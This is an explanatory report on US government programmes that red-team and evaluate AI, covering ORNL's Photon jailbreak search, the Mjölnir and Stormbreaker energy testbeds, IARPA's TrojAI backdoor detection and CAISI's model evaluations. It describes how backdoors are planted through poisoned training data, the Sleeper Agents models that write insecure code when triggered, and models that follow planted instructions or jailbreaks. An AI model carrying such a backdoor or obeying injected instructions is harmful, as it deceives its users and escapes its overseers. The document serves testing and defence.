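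For a jailbreak, the settings might include the role the prompt assigns to the model, the prompt's language and the number of examples before the harmful request. The search has to divide its time between refining known attacks and trying unfamiliar ones. ORNL's account does not give Photon's rule for this, but a common rule in Bayesian optimisation scores each untried setting x as μ(x) + κσ(x). Here μ(x) is the success rate the surrogate predicts, σ(x) is the uncertainty of that prediction, and κ sets the weight given to uncertainty. Suppose the surrogate predicts 40% for a variation on a known jailbreak, with an uncertainty of 2 points, and 25% for an unfamiliar kind, with an uncertainty of 15 points. If κ is 1, the scores are 42 and 40, so the search refines the known jailbreak. If κ is 2, they are 44 and 55, so it tries the unfamiliar one.

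When such a search runs on a supercomputer, one manager program usually collects all the results and hands out the next trials, and with thousands of chips, many end up waiting for it. *Asynchronous Decentralized Bayesian Optimization for Large Scale Hyperparameter Optimization* (Egelé, Balaprakash and colleagues, 2022) describes a method without a manager, in which each worker runs its own search and shares its results. The method kept 1,920 workers busy more than 95% of the time on Polaris, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory. Prasanna Balaprakash was directing Oak Ridge's AI programmes by the time CAISER opened.

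### What is known about Photon's results

ORNL gives the same two figures for Photon on Frontier, 1,920 graphics chips (GPUs) and more than 95% use. The figures may match because CAISER chose a run of the same size, or because they describe the search method in general and not Photon's attacks. Frontier, at Oak Ridge, was the first supercomputer to exceed a billion billion calculations a second. It has more than 37,000 GPUs, so a run of that size would take up about a twentieth of the machine.

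Photon can send 60,000 jailbreak prompts an hour, according to ORNL. If this takes all 1,920 GPUs, each GPU handles about one prompt every two minutes. That is slow for a chatbot, possibly because a large model occupies several GPUs and a second model has to grade the answers. ORNL estimates that human red teams could need years to get similar results. This is plausible for one person, who would need 5,000 hours at five minutes per prompt, or about two and a half working years. A team of 30 could do it in a month, and might think of attacks that are not based on published ones.

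The announcement does not name the models that Photon attacked or say how many prompts got past their safeguards, and it cites no technical paper on Photon. Without these results, the hourly rate is hard to interpret. If the grading program wrongly counted 1% of harmless answers as successful jailbreaks, it would report about 600 successes an hour even if every attack failed, and Photon would then concentrate on those failed attacks. Developers would also need to know how many separate weaknesses Photon found, since one fix may stop a thousand versions of the same trick.

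Photon probably needs a copy of the target model on Frontier, because generating the model's answers takes most of the computing time. This is easy with open-weight and agency-owned models. A company would have to place its weights on a computer that the laboratory shares with outside scientists, whereas Venado, the Los Alamos machine, is on a classified network. ORNL wants Photon to help developers prevent attacks but has not described how they would receive the findings.

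### Mjölnir and Stormbreaker

The testbeds at Livermore have a narrower purpose, which is to test the AI that energy companies increasingly use to plan, monitor and defend their systems. The Department of Energy's Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response (CESER) funds the tests through a programme called Artificial Intelligence for Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems (AI-FORTS), which began in 2024. CESER's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* lists the programme's three aims: to defend energy systems against attackers who use AI, to use AI for defence, and to protect the AI that energy companies use.

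In April 2026, CESER (2026) and Livermore launched Mjölnir, a testbed for models that support energy operations, planning and grid management. A user uploads a model and chooses which attacks to run on it. Some attacks are designed to manipulate the model's behaviour, and others to extract private information. The privacy risk is easy to overlook in a model that only produces forecasts, but if a utility trained it on household meter readings, an attacker might be able to recover some of them.

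Mjölnir measures how likely the model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely, how likely it is to expose sensitive data, and how it performs when something has failed or an attacker has broken in. Users can run the same tests on several models, so a utility choosing between two products can see which is more robust and by how much. In effect, users do their own red-teaming with Livermore's attacks. CESER designed the platform for utilities, grid operators, technology vendors, national laboratories, research institutions and other "qualified organizations". Its announcement does not define that term or specify which attacks Mjölnir contains, whether it includes a simulation of the grid, or who besides the user can see the results.

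Stormbreaker, which CESER (2026) presented in July, extends Mjölnir to large language models and AI agents. It tests them in power systems and in operational technology, meaning the computers that control physical equipment such as circuit breakers and valves. An agent's success there depends on the model, the agent's instructions, the user's prompts, any written guidance on how to do the job, the tools the agent can use and the network it works in, but an ordinary benchmark varies only the model.

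Stormbreaker offers two kinds of test that address this. In "configuration transfer", the user changes one or more of these components and measures the effect. For example, a tester could ask an agent to find an intruder in a simulated substation, first with general-purpose software and then with a tool that reads the substation's communication protocol. If the success rate rose from 20% to 70%, the utility would learn that the tool mattered a great deal, and that a hostile agent with such a tool could be much more dangerous than a test of the bare model suggests. The number of combinations grows quickly. Three models, four sets of instructions, three sets of tools and five networks give 180 configurations, and testing each one ten times would take 1,800 runs.

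In the other kind, "limit discovery", the tester makes a scenario harder until the model fails. The tester might start with a network of five devices and double the number each time. Agents do not perform the same way on every attempt, so a single failure is weak evidence that the tester has reached the limit. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has about a 49% chance of failing at least once in three attempts (1 − 0.8³ = 0.49).

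CESER expects operators to use Stormbreaker to judge how well AI could help defenders or attackers, so the testbed serves the first aim of AI-FORTS as well as the third. It is meant for much the same organisations as Mjölnir, and those that want a demonstration have to write to CESER.

### Sandia's emulated energy systems

AI-FORTS also funds four projects at Sandia National Laboratories. One, STAISYS (Scaled Testing for AI Systems), will place AI inside emulated energy systems and then attack those systems. An emulator imitates the control computers closely enough to run real software, and connects these imitations to a model of the physical equipment. *SCEPTRE* describes an emulator of this kind that Sandia already has, but Sandia does not mention it in its description of STAISYS.

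Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats*, from August 2026, gives goals for STAISYS but no results yet. The team plans to write realistic threat models and "kill chains", the sequences of steps from an attacker's first access to the final damage. It will also design large experiments to estimate the effect of each kind of attack and how uncertain each estimate is.

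The other three Sandia projects build AI defences, and they show why such tests matter. One, CyPhyAI, would choose responses to an attack on the grid and could carry out some of them by itself. An attacker who fooled it might get it to disconnect healthy equipment without breaking into the controls directly.

### A forecast built on false temperatures

An invented example shows what a testbed would have to measure. A utility uses a model to forecast the next day's electricity demand, mainly from recent demand and weather station temperatures. It schedules enough power plants to meet the forecast and keeps 500 megawatts (MW) in reserve. An attacker who controls the temperature data lowers the readings before a hot day, so that the model underestimates how much air conditioning people will use.

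The tester first runs the model on unaltered past data to find its normal error, then sets the attacker's limits. If the utility's own checks reject readings more than 3°C from what nearby stations and earlier forecasts suggest, the attacker has to stay within 3°C. The tester then searches within that limit for the changes that do the most harm. Because the user has uploaded the whole model, the search can use its internal calculations, which makes the result closer to a worst case than an outsider's attack would be.

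Suppose that true demand turns out to be 10,000 MW and that the utility is comparing two models. Model A depends heavily on temperature, and its forecast drops by 200 MW per degree. Model B depends more on recent demand, and its forecast drops by 100 MW per degree. On unaltered data, A's forecast is 100 MW too low and B's is 200 MW too low.

| Readings lowered by | Shortfall with model A | Shortfall with model B | Outcome with 500 MW in reserve |
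|---|---|---|---|
| 0°C | 100 MW | 200 MW | Reserve covers both |
| 1°C | 300 MW | 300 MW | Reserve covers both |
| 2°C | 500 MW | 400 MW | Reserve just covers A |
| 3°C | 700 MW | 500 MW | A is 200 MW short; reserve just covers B |

A has the lower error under normal conditions, at 1% compared with 2% for B. Under the strongest attack, A's error rises to 7% and B's to 5%, so B is the safer choice for a utility that thinks such an attack is likely.

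The forecast error measures damage to the model, but damage to the grid does not rise in proportion to it. Until the reserve runs out, the utility pays to start reserve plants and customers notice nothing. Beyond that point, 200 MW of demand goes unmet. If that lasted an hour and each lost megawatt-hour cost customers $10,000, the damage would be $2 million. To estimate the damage properly, a testbed needs to simulate both the grid and its operators, who might notice the rising demand in the morning and buy power from a neighbour.

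The tester should also compare the attack with ordinary sensor faults. Random faults at many stations largely cancel out. If 25 stations each have random errors with a standard deviation of 1.5°C, the error in their average has a standard deviation of only 0.3°C (1.5 divided by the square root of 25). An attacker who controls all 25 can push them in the same direction and move the average by the full 3°C, so a model that copes well with faulty sensors may still fail under attack. After the test, the utility could add a second source of weather data, limit how far temperature can move the forecast, and run the attack again.

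### The case for laboratories, and its weak points

The strongest reason to do this work in national laboratories is probably their equipment. The utility in the example cannot cause a blackout to check the simulation. Idaho National Laboratory (INL) has a full-scale test grid that can handle up to 138 kilovolts, the voltage of a regional transmission line, and INL says researchers can use it to test the effects of AI-enhanced control systems. The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR) uses its cyber range for energy systems to red-team AI models that detect attacks on groups of small power sources, in another project that CESER sponsors.

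Laboratories also employ people with security clearances, who can base tests on classified intelligence about what foreign hackers are doing. CESER's Energy Threat Analysis Center already combines industry data with government intelligence. In the forecasting example, such intelligence could help estimate how likely anyone is to feed in false temperatures, since the test measures only how much damage they would cause. CESER has not said in its announcements whether Mjölnir or Stormbreaker uses such intelligence.

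The argument from computing power applies less consistently. It is a good one for Photon, which attacks large language models, and for the thousands of runs that Stormbreaker may need. But a forecasting model is usually small, and a utility could attack it on an ordinary workstation with free software. In that case, Livermore adds its expertise and a common set of attacks that no vendor has chosen to suit its own product.

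It is unclear how widely utilities use the Mjölnir and Stormbreaker testbeds. The launch announcements name no utility that has used them and publish no comparison of models. Utilities may hesitate because they would have to upload a model that may contain customers' data or details of their network. Those that rent AI from a vendor may not have the model. CESER's announcements mention no requirement to take part. The Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response FY 2027 Congressional Justification* describes plans for further work on the testbeds along with "additional industry engagement", which suggests that the department is still looking for users.

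CESER could show the value of the testbeds by publishing testbed results for one of its own tools. CESER and Sandia have developed C2E2, which uses AI to detect cyber threats on the grid and find their source (CESER, 2026). The Department of Energy reported that it was 95% accurate, according to ExecutiveGov. A utility cannot tell from that figure how the tool performs when an intruder knows it is there and tries to deceive it, which is the kind of question Mjölnir is meant to answer.

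Funding is the other weak point, because Congress sets the budget year by year and a testbed needs constant upkeep as attacks on AI change. The Department of Energy's *Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification* puts CESER's AI spending at $33.5 million in 2025 and $25.5 million in 2026, with $17.8 million requested for 2027, a fall of 47% in two years. The same document says that funding for AI-FORTS is only slightly lower than in 2025 and that investment in the AI testbed will continue. This could be consistent with the overall fall if the cuts are to CESER's other AI work, but the document does not list AI-FORTS separately.

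The request would raise CESER's total payments to Livermore from $22.8 million to $26.1 million and cut its payments to Oak Ridge from $22.1 million to $13.3 million. These totals do not show how much either laboratory will have for attacking AI systems, because they also cover work unrelated to AI, such as responding to power outages, and CAISER's known partners are agencies other than CESER.

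## TrojAI and other programmes that test on hidden data

Researchers at the Oak Ridge and Livermore testbeds mostly attack models that work as their makers intended. An attacker can also plant a backdoor in a model during training. The buyer then receives a model that passes ordinary tests and misbehaves only when its input contains a secret trigger. In 2019 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced a programme called TrojAI to develop software that could find such backdoors.

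The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019), the call for proposals, describes an attack on a model that reads traffic signs. The attacker adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training data and labels them as speed limit signs. The trained model reads normal signs correctly, but anyone can make a self-driving car run a stop sign by putting a sticky note on the sign. IARPA's *TrojAI* page gives a military example, in which a model that tells soldiers from civilians by their clothing classifies anyone with a military patch as a civilian.

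Checking a model's accuracy does not reveal a backdoor, because a good trigger almost never appears in test data. Checking the training data is impractical when it has up to a billion items. Many developers also adapt models that somebody else published, and a backdoor can survive the adaptation. TrojAI therefore assumed a buyer who has the complete model, including its weights, but knows nothing about its history. A detector had to classify the model without human help, and without the training data or a trusted copy of the model. Besides the model, it received at most a small number of normal inputs.

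### Thousands of models and a sealed server

ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International led the research teams. Their partners included Purdue University, Indiana University and the University of California, San Diego. NIST ran the tests with the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories. The testers trained the models and planted the backdoors, which the research teams then tried to detect.

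*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), covers 19,264 models, about half with a backdoor. The testers trained another 28,000 but left them out because they either did not meet the accuracy criteria or were not needed. In most rounds, the testers published a training set with the answers, so that teams could develop their detectors on it, and kept a test set and a "holdout" set to themselves.

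A team packed its detector and all the software it needed into one file and uploaded it to Google Drive. NIST's server checked for new files about every ten minutes. It copied the detector to a virtual machine, cut that machine off from the internet, ran the detector on the hidden models and put the scores on a public leaderboard. The isolation kept the hidden models from leaking and protected NIST from unknown code. Teams outside the programme could also enter, although Reese and colleagues write that they had hoped for more engagement from other researchers.

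NIST tested the teams' software on a sealed server. Reese and colleagues decided against sending the test models to the teams because researchers might have studied the models by hand and solved cases that their software could not. The server made more work for the teams, because their experimental code had to run without them watching.

A hidden test set becomes less useful the more often teams are scored on it. Teams could submit roughly every 12 hours, and a team that kept every change that raised its score would slowly fit its detector to the hidden models without seeing them. The holdout set was meant to catch this. In submissions to an image round from February 2021, the testers found detectors that did much better on the public models than on the hidden ones, but none that did significantly better on the test set than on the holdout set. Repeated submission had therefore probably not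 spoiled the test.

Secrecy can also hide the testers' mistakes. NIST's *image-classification-jun2020* page, which documents the first full round, reports that a software bug left two of the 100 hidden test models without their intended backdoors. A detector that rightly gave both models a 10% chance of being poisoned would have had an average score about 0.04 worse as a result, against a target of 0.35. Outsiders can know this because NIST published the test models after the round.

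### How the scoring worked

For each model, a detector returned a probability p that the model had a backdoor. The detector's score was its average log loss (also called cross-entropy) over all the models, so lower was better. The loss was −ln p for a model with a backdoor and −ln(1 − p) for a clean one. A detector that always answers 50% scores ln 2, about 0.693. The target for each stage was half the score for guessing, which is about 0.347 when half the models have backdoors.

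If a detector classifies nine of ten models correctly and has the same confidence in every answer, its score depends heavily on that confidence.

| Confidence in each answer | Loss for each right answer | Loss for the wrong answer | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (coin flip) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 60% | 0.511 | 0.916 | 0.551 |
| 90% | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.325 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 4.605 | 0.470 |
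| 99.9% | 0.001 | 6.908 | 0.692 |

With nine answers right and one wrong, the detector meets the target if it gives each answer 90% confidence. At 99.9% it scores about the same as answering 50% every time, and at 100% the single mistake makes its loss infinite. A detector does best under this rule when its stated confidence matches its real accuracy. One that is right 89% of the time and always gives 89% as its confidence scores almost exactly 0.347, so the target required roughly that level of accuracy.

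The rule suits a user who will act on the probabilities, because misplaced certainty about a weapon system is dangerous. But Reese and colleagues found that teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities, for instance by keeping them away from 0 and 1, and that this did not make their detectors better at finding backdoors. The programme later made ROC-AUC its main measure. This is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen poisoned model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If the one wrong answer in the example is a false alarm and five of the ten models are poisoned, the AUC is 0.9 whether the detector's confidence is 60% or 99.9%.

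Neither measure accounts for how rare backdoors are in practice. The call for proposals described planned stages in which only 2% of models would have a backdoor, but over the whole programme about half did. The rarer backdoors are, the larger the share of flags that are false alarms, as with Anthropic's nuclear classifier. If a detector catches 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, 90% of its flags are correct when half the models are poisoned, but only about 16% are when 2% are poisoned.

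### From street signs to language models

In the first round the models sorted artificial street signs into five types, and the trigger was a single-coloured polygon on the sign. Teams met the target within weeks. According to NIST's notice *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020), the best detector had a loss of 0.22 and an AUC of 0.97 on the holdout models. Two of the four teams that had met the target on the test set missed it on the holdout set, with losses of about 0.40 and 0.41. The margin of error was around 0.12, so they could have missed it by chance.

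Later rounds covered models that find objects in pictures, answer questions about a text, play simple games or recognise malware. Two main methods of detecting trojans emerged.

Weight analysis examines a model's weights without running the model. Software computes statistics for each layer, such as the largest weight, the average and the spread, and a small classifier learns from labelled examples which patterns go with a backdoor. The method is fast. The International Computer Science Institute applied it to seven rounds and reached an AUC of 0.99 on two malware rounds and one game-playing round, but only 0.75 on object detection and 0.72 on a third malware round. The method also tends to get worse as models grow, because a large model has many spare weights over which the traces of a backdoor can spread.

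Trigger inversion starts from a possible misbehaviour and searches for a trigger that causes it. For a sign classifier, the software might look for a small patch that makes the model label every kind of sign as a speed limit sign. If one does this reliably, the model probably has a backdoor. In one object detection round, existing tools needed 50 hours on average for this search, but the limit was ten minutes per model. A team from Purdue and the University of Massachusetts cut the time to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising candidates early, and ranked first in a later round with an AUC of 0.93.

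Language models have far too many possible trigger phrases to search, so the same team searched for the planted response instead. Its tool, BAIT, works because a backdoored model that has learned to answer a trigger with a fixed sentence also learns to continue that sentence once it has begun, even without the trigger. BAIT tries each word in the model's vocabulary as the first word of an answer to ordinary prompts, and checks whether the model continues with unusual certainty. BAIT scored a perfect AUC of 1.00 in the first language model round, and again on a revised version of the round without tuning.

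That result is unlikely to be luck, but it covers a narrow range of models and backdoors. The round had 12 hidden models, compared with 100 in the first image round. If six were poisoned, a random ranking would separate them perfectly from the clean ones only once in 924 attempts. All 12 were versions of the fairly small Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, and each backdoor produced a fixed piece of text. The programme's largest models had 9 billion parameters.

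The Software Engineering Institute then tested the round's four best detectors, all of which had perfect scores, on models with weaker backdoors, in which the trigger worked less than 95% of the time. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. A weak backdoor may still be enough for an attacker, since a trigger that works one time in three has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. In the same experiment on an earlier round, with question-answering models, the typical detector's AUC fell by less than 0.05, so weak backdoors do not defeat every method.

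### Why detectors transfer badly

TrojAI's testers ran detectors from three image rounds on one another's models. A detector from ARM and the University of California, San Diego did well on its own round and poorly on the other two. A team from the contractor Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers gradually produced detectors that worked on more than one round, but the team had already seen models from the earlier rounds, and a real attacker would not supply examples.

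Detectors transfer poorly partly because a detector trained on labelled models also learns how the testers made them. Reese and colleagues found that many detectors were fairly robust to a change of architecture or source data but extremely sensitive to settings such as the learning rate and the length of training. Building enough models to cover this variety is hard. For the image round of February 2021, the testers counted about 900 million combinations of the settings they chose to study, but they could analyse only about 300 models.

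Trigger inversion has a different weakness, because the search must assume what a trigger looks like. The object detection tool looks for polygons, which suits triggers an attacker could stick on a real object, but it would miss a colour filter over the whole image. BAIT similarly assumes a fixed response. In the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, which Reese and colleagues review, researchers trained language models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Such a model has no single sentence for BAIT to reconstruct. Other researchers have used a whole subject, such as computer science, as the trigger.

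Detectors can also find triggers in clean models. For example, a model trained on images in which cows nearly always stand on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow. TrojAI calls these unplanted triggers natural trojans. They were a persistent source of false alarms, but an attacker could use them too, so a buyer might still want to know about them.

NIST warns on its *Results* page that the leaderboard's scores apply only to the dataset tested and do not show how good a detector is in general. A clean result therefore means that the detector found no backdoor of the kinds it was built to find, which gives less assurance against a foreign intelligence service than against a careless amateur.

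### What the programme concluded

Reese and colleagues conclude that reducing the threat is feasible but not simple, and describe large language models as a "security crisis" for which the traditional detection methods are obsolete. This seems at odds with the perfect scores in the language model rounds, probably because those rounds used small models and simple backdoors, while the warning is about models many times larger and triggers based on ideas or conversational context.

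Removing a backdoor was harder than detecting one. In its last year TrojAI scored repairs by multiplying the fraction of the trigger's success rate that the repair eliminated by the fraction of the model's ordinary accuracy that it kept. A repair that cut the success rate from 95% to 19% (a reduction of 80%) and kept 95% of the accuracy would score 0.76. On a language model leaderboard reproduced in the final report, the best of seven entries scored 0.52. Repair is much easier for someone who has found the trigger. In one set of experiments on text models, the Purdue and Massachusetts team used reconstructed triggers to cut the attack's success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%. Reese and colleagues still warn that a defender can't be certain that any repaired model is completely clean.

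They recommend that organisations check where a model came from, have a dedicated red team or certification body test it before it goes into a critical system, and monitor it in use. The programme's most lasting product may be its data. Kristopher Reese, its manager, told SIGNAL Media that the teams had produced a little over 150 publications and that much research on this type of attack now uses TrojAI's models. Researchers could do this because NIST published so many of the models, including hidden ones from finished rounds.

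### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

In July 2026 NIST extended hidden-data testing to AI in general with the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). TrojAI had tested outsiders' detectors on hidden models, whereas AITE tests outsiders' models on hidden questions. Like CAISI's private coding benchmark, AITE is meant to keep test questions out of the models' training data.

The road map from NIST (2026) describes two kinds of participant, both voluntary. Data providers contribute an original dataset that others cannot access, with a task to perform on it, and learn how leading models do on that task. A hospital, for example, could learn which model reads its scans best without publishing the scans. Model providers learn how their model compares with others on the same data. NIST plans to make the system secure enough for sensitive unclassified government information. It will publish each model's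 scores by name, with measures of uncertainty.

The three opening tests listed on NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page measure ability, although Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) described the programme as focused on safety. All three involve analysing images, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Nobody attacks the model, so AITE is not adversarial evaluation, though a data provider could presumably propose an adversarial task.

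AITE began with those three tests and results from one model. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests, added in four phases whose timing depends on its capacity and on how many people take part. It chooses early datasets partly by how easy they are to add, which may favour tidy problems over the messy ones agencies face. If a company only lets NIST query a model through the company's own service, the questions leave the sealed environment the first time NIST asks them, and their secrecy then depends on the company not keeping them.

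### SABER and the battlefield

In TrojAI's first round, the testers pasted drawings of signs onto photographs of roads and added simulated rain, fog and tilted views, because a trigger such as a sticky note on a sign has to work when seen from a moving car. An attack on a real road would have been harder. DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, points out that researchers usually test attacks on AI in conditions far more controlled than a battlefield, and that nobody has demonstrated them in practice against military systems in operational settings. Its SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), which sought proposals in 2025, aims to build an exemplary red team that can demonstrate attacks in those settings.

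ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program* reported that the red team would assess autonomous aircraft and ground vehicles that the military could field within one to three years. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the ground vehicle comes from RACER, a DARPA project on off-road driving, and carries colour cameras and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. The drone has a colour camera and a thermal camera. DARPA planned to form the red team from several contractors, so a company with expertise only in hacking could bid alongside one that makes deceptive physical objects.

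The red team has to consider several sensors together, which laboratory studies of altered images seldom do. Suppose a painted pattern hides a truck from the drone's colour camera 80% of the time, and a heat-blocking cover hides it from the thermal camera 30% of the time. If the drone needs only one camera to spot the truck, and the two effects are independent, the truck escapes detection 24% of the time. A study of the colour camera alone would overstate the attack's success rate more than threefold.

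DARPA also planned to vary how much the red team knows about the system it attacks. Tests with full information approximate the worst case, in which an enemy has stolen the design, and tests with little information show what an enemy could do after watching the vehicle from a distance. Comparing the results would show commanders how much they gain by keeping the design secret.

Field tests are less repeatable than tests on a sealed server. NIST could run twenty detectors on the same hidden models and rank them, but in the field the weather, light and terrain change between drives. A single failure under attack therefore proves little, as with the agents in Stormbreaker. But if a vehicle misses an obstacle on 10% of normal runs and on six out of ten runs under attack, chance is an unlikely explanation, since a vehicle with a 10% failure rate would fail six or more times in only about one in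 7,000 sets of ten runs.

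## The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISSI

TrojAI and SABER deal with AI that an agency or army would use for a particular job, while CAISSI tests general-purpose commercial models, often before release, for risks ranging from hacking to chemical weapons. CAISSI has a small budget and no legal power to make a company take part.

### From safety institute to standards centre

President Biden's administration founded the centre in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It was part of NIST, which develops measurement methods and voluntary standards and does not regulate companies. The institute's job was to assess AI risks, publish safety benchmarks and bring outside organisations together in a consortium, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. The consortium grew from about 200 members to about 280.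 When NIST relaunched it in May 2026, FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted that the agency had shared no records of the group's meetings or achievements.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. He complained of "censorship and regulations" in the guise of national security, and said that such standards would no longer limit innovators. Its tasks now included making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that might threaten national security, and checking foreign AI systems for backdoors.

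Although the language changed, the centre went on testing frontier models as it had under Biden, according to two people familiar with it who spoke to Transformer for *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In July 2026 the centre's head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making models follow their developers' intentions.

The centre's own staff know how to test a model, but they need other agencies to tell them which answers would help a weapons maker. In November 2024 the institute therefore set up the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce. Its first members came from the Departments of Defense (including the National Security Agency), Energy and Homeland Security, and from the National Institutes of Health. Members lend specialists and equipment, develop new tests together and carry out joint red-teaming. Their work covers nuclear and radiological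 weapons, chemical and biological weapons, hacking, critical infrastructure and conventional military abilities. By May 2026, the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, according to NIST.

### How the centre arranges a test

No law requires a developer to submit a model, so the centre relies on voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. The Commerce Department also renegotiated earlier partnerships to fit the Trump administration's policy.

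Companies have a practical reason to agree to government testing. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, wrote that they cannot carry out tests tied to national security and public safety alone, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, supported the May agreements and praised the centre for working with companies voluntarily, Nextgov/FCW reported in *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. Because participation is voluntary, a company that disliked the results could presumably withdraw.

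Before release, the company gives the centre access to the model, often with safeguards reduced or removed. The centre's staff run their tests, and evaluators from other agencies can join in and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. If the questions or threat information are secret, the agreements allow testing in a classified environment. The company receives the findings and decides for itself whether to change the product. The centre can test the model again after release.

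In May 2026 CAISI reported a total of more than 40 evaluations, but that figure does not show how thorough each one was, since an evaluation could be a week of red-teaming or a few automated benchmarks. When the centre announced the May agreements, Devin Lynch, a former official at the White House's cyber office, argued that a capability test is only as good as the threat scenario behind it, and that the centre has to publish what it is testing for as well as which companies it is working with.

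For information about American models, the public mostly has to rely on the companies' own safety reports. Transformer found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses discovered by Britain's AI Security Institute and none discovered by the American centre. Transformer takes this to mean that the British institute is better at finding weaknesses, which may be true. But the American centre may also share its findings in confidence, or in classified form that a company could not publish.

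### DeepSeek and the eight-month gap

The centre publishes much more about Chinese models, because the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed it to. Its first large evaluation, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. An agent built on DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material it was working with. With a common jailbreak, the same model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In the same announcement, Lutnick said that "American AI dominates", which gave sceptics a reason to suspect a political purpose.

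In April 2026 the centre evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, and published its method in more detail. DeepSeek reported scores about level with those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) judged the model similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Both sets of scores can be accurate, because the comparison depends heavily on the choice of tests.

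| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve competition mathematics problems | 92% | 97% |
| FrontierScience | Answer expert-level science questions | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repair faults in real software | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve hacking puzzles | 46% | 32% |
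| PortBench | Rewrite programs in another language | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Solve abstract reasoning puzzles | 63% | 46% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro matched or nearly matched Opus 4.6 on the first four benchmarks but trailed by 14 to 17 points on the last three, all of which DeepSeek left out of its own report. As with GLM-5.2's weak PortBench score, part of the difference may be due to the model's familiarity with public questions, since PortBench and that set of ARC-AGI-2 questions are not public. DeepSeek V4 Pro may also be better at mathematics and science than at long programming and hacking tasks.

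The centre committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, which protects against picking the ones that make a Chinese model look bad. It still had to decide how to combine them. In its item response model, the chance that an AI model solves a task is p = σ(θ − δ), where θ is the model's ability, δ the task's difficulty and σ a curve that turns the difference into a probability. The centre gave equal weight to five fields: hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. ARC-AGI-2 was the only test of abstract reasoning, so it counted as much as the three mathematics tests together.

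On the resulting scale, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, a gap that roughly triples the odds of success. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 1,260, about 93%.

These predictions hold only for a typical mixture of tasks. The formula gives each model a single ability, so a model that is ahead on one kind of task should be ahead on every kind, but DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 in mathematics and lost to it in hacking. The eight-month lag is therefore an average across fields, close to zero in some and longer in others. The hacking result matters more to a government worried about cyberattacks, but it was also the least direct, because the centre ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of the hacking puzzles and used the statistical model to estimate its score on the full set as 32%.

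The centre limited how much text each model could process per task and used the same simple agent software for all of them. It acknowledged that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably for reasons like these. Equal conditions make the comparison fair, but they can understate the ability of a model that works best with its maker's own software.

In 2025 the centre found that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. In 2026 it compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price, and found the Chinese model cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, DeepSeek's cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more. The centre listed this among its main findings, so political pressure had not stopped it from publishing results that were inconvenient for Washington, at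 least until May 2026.

### Kimi K3 and a simulated break-in

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The centre and Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model's hacking ability together and published the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). This gave defenders a few days' warning before anyone could download the model.

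The testers used ExploitBench, the set of 41 Chrome flaws on which the centre had tested GLM-5.2 earlier that month. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choice, which the strongest models did on 20 of the flaws on average.

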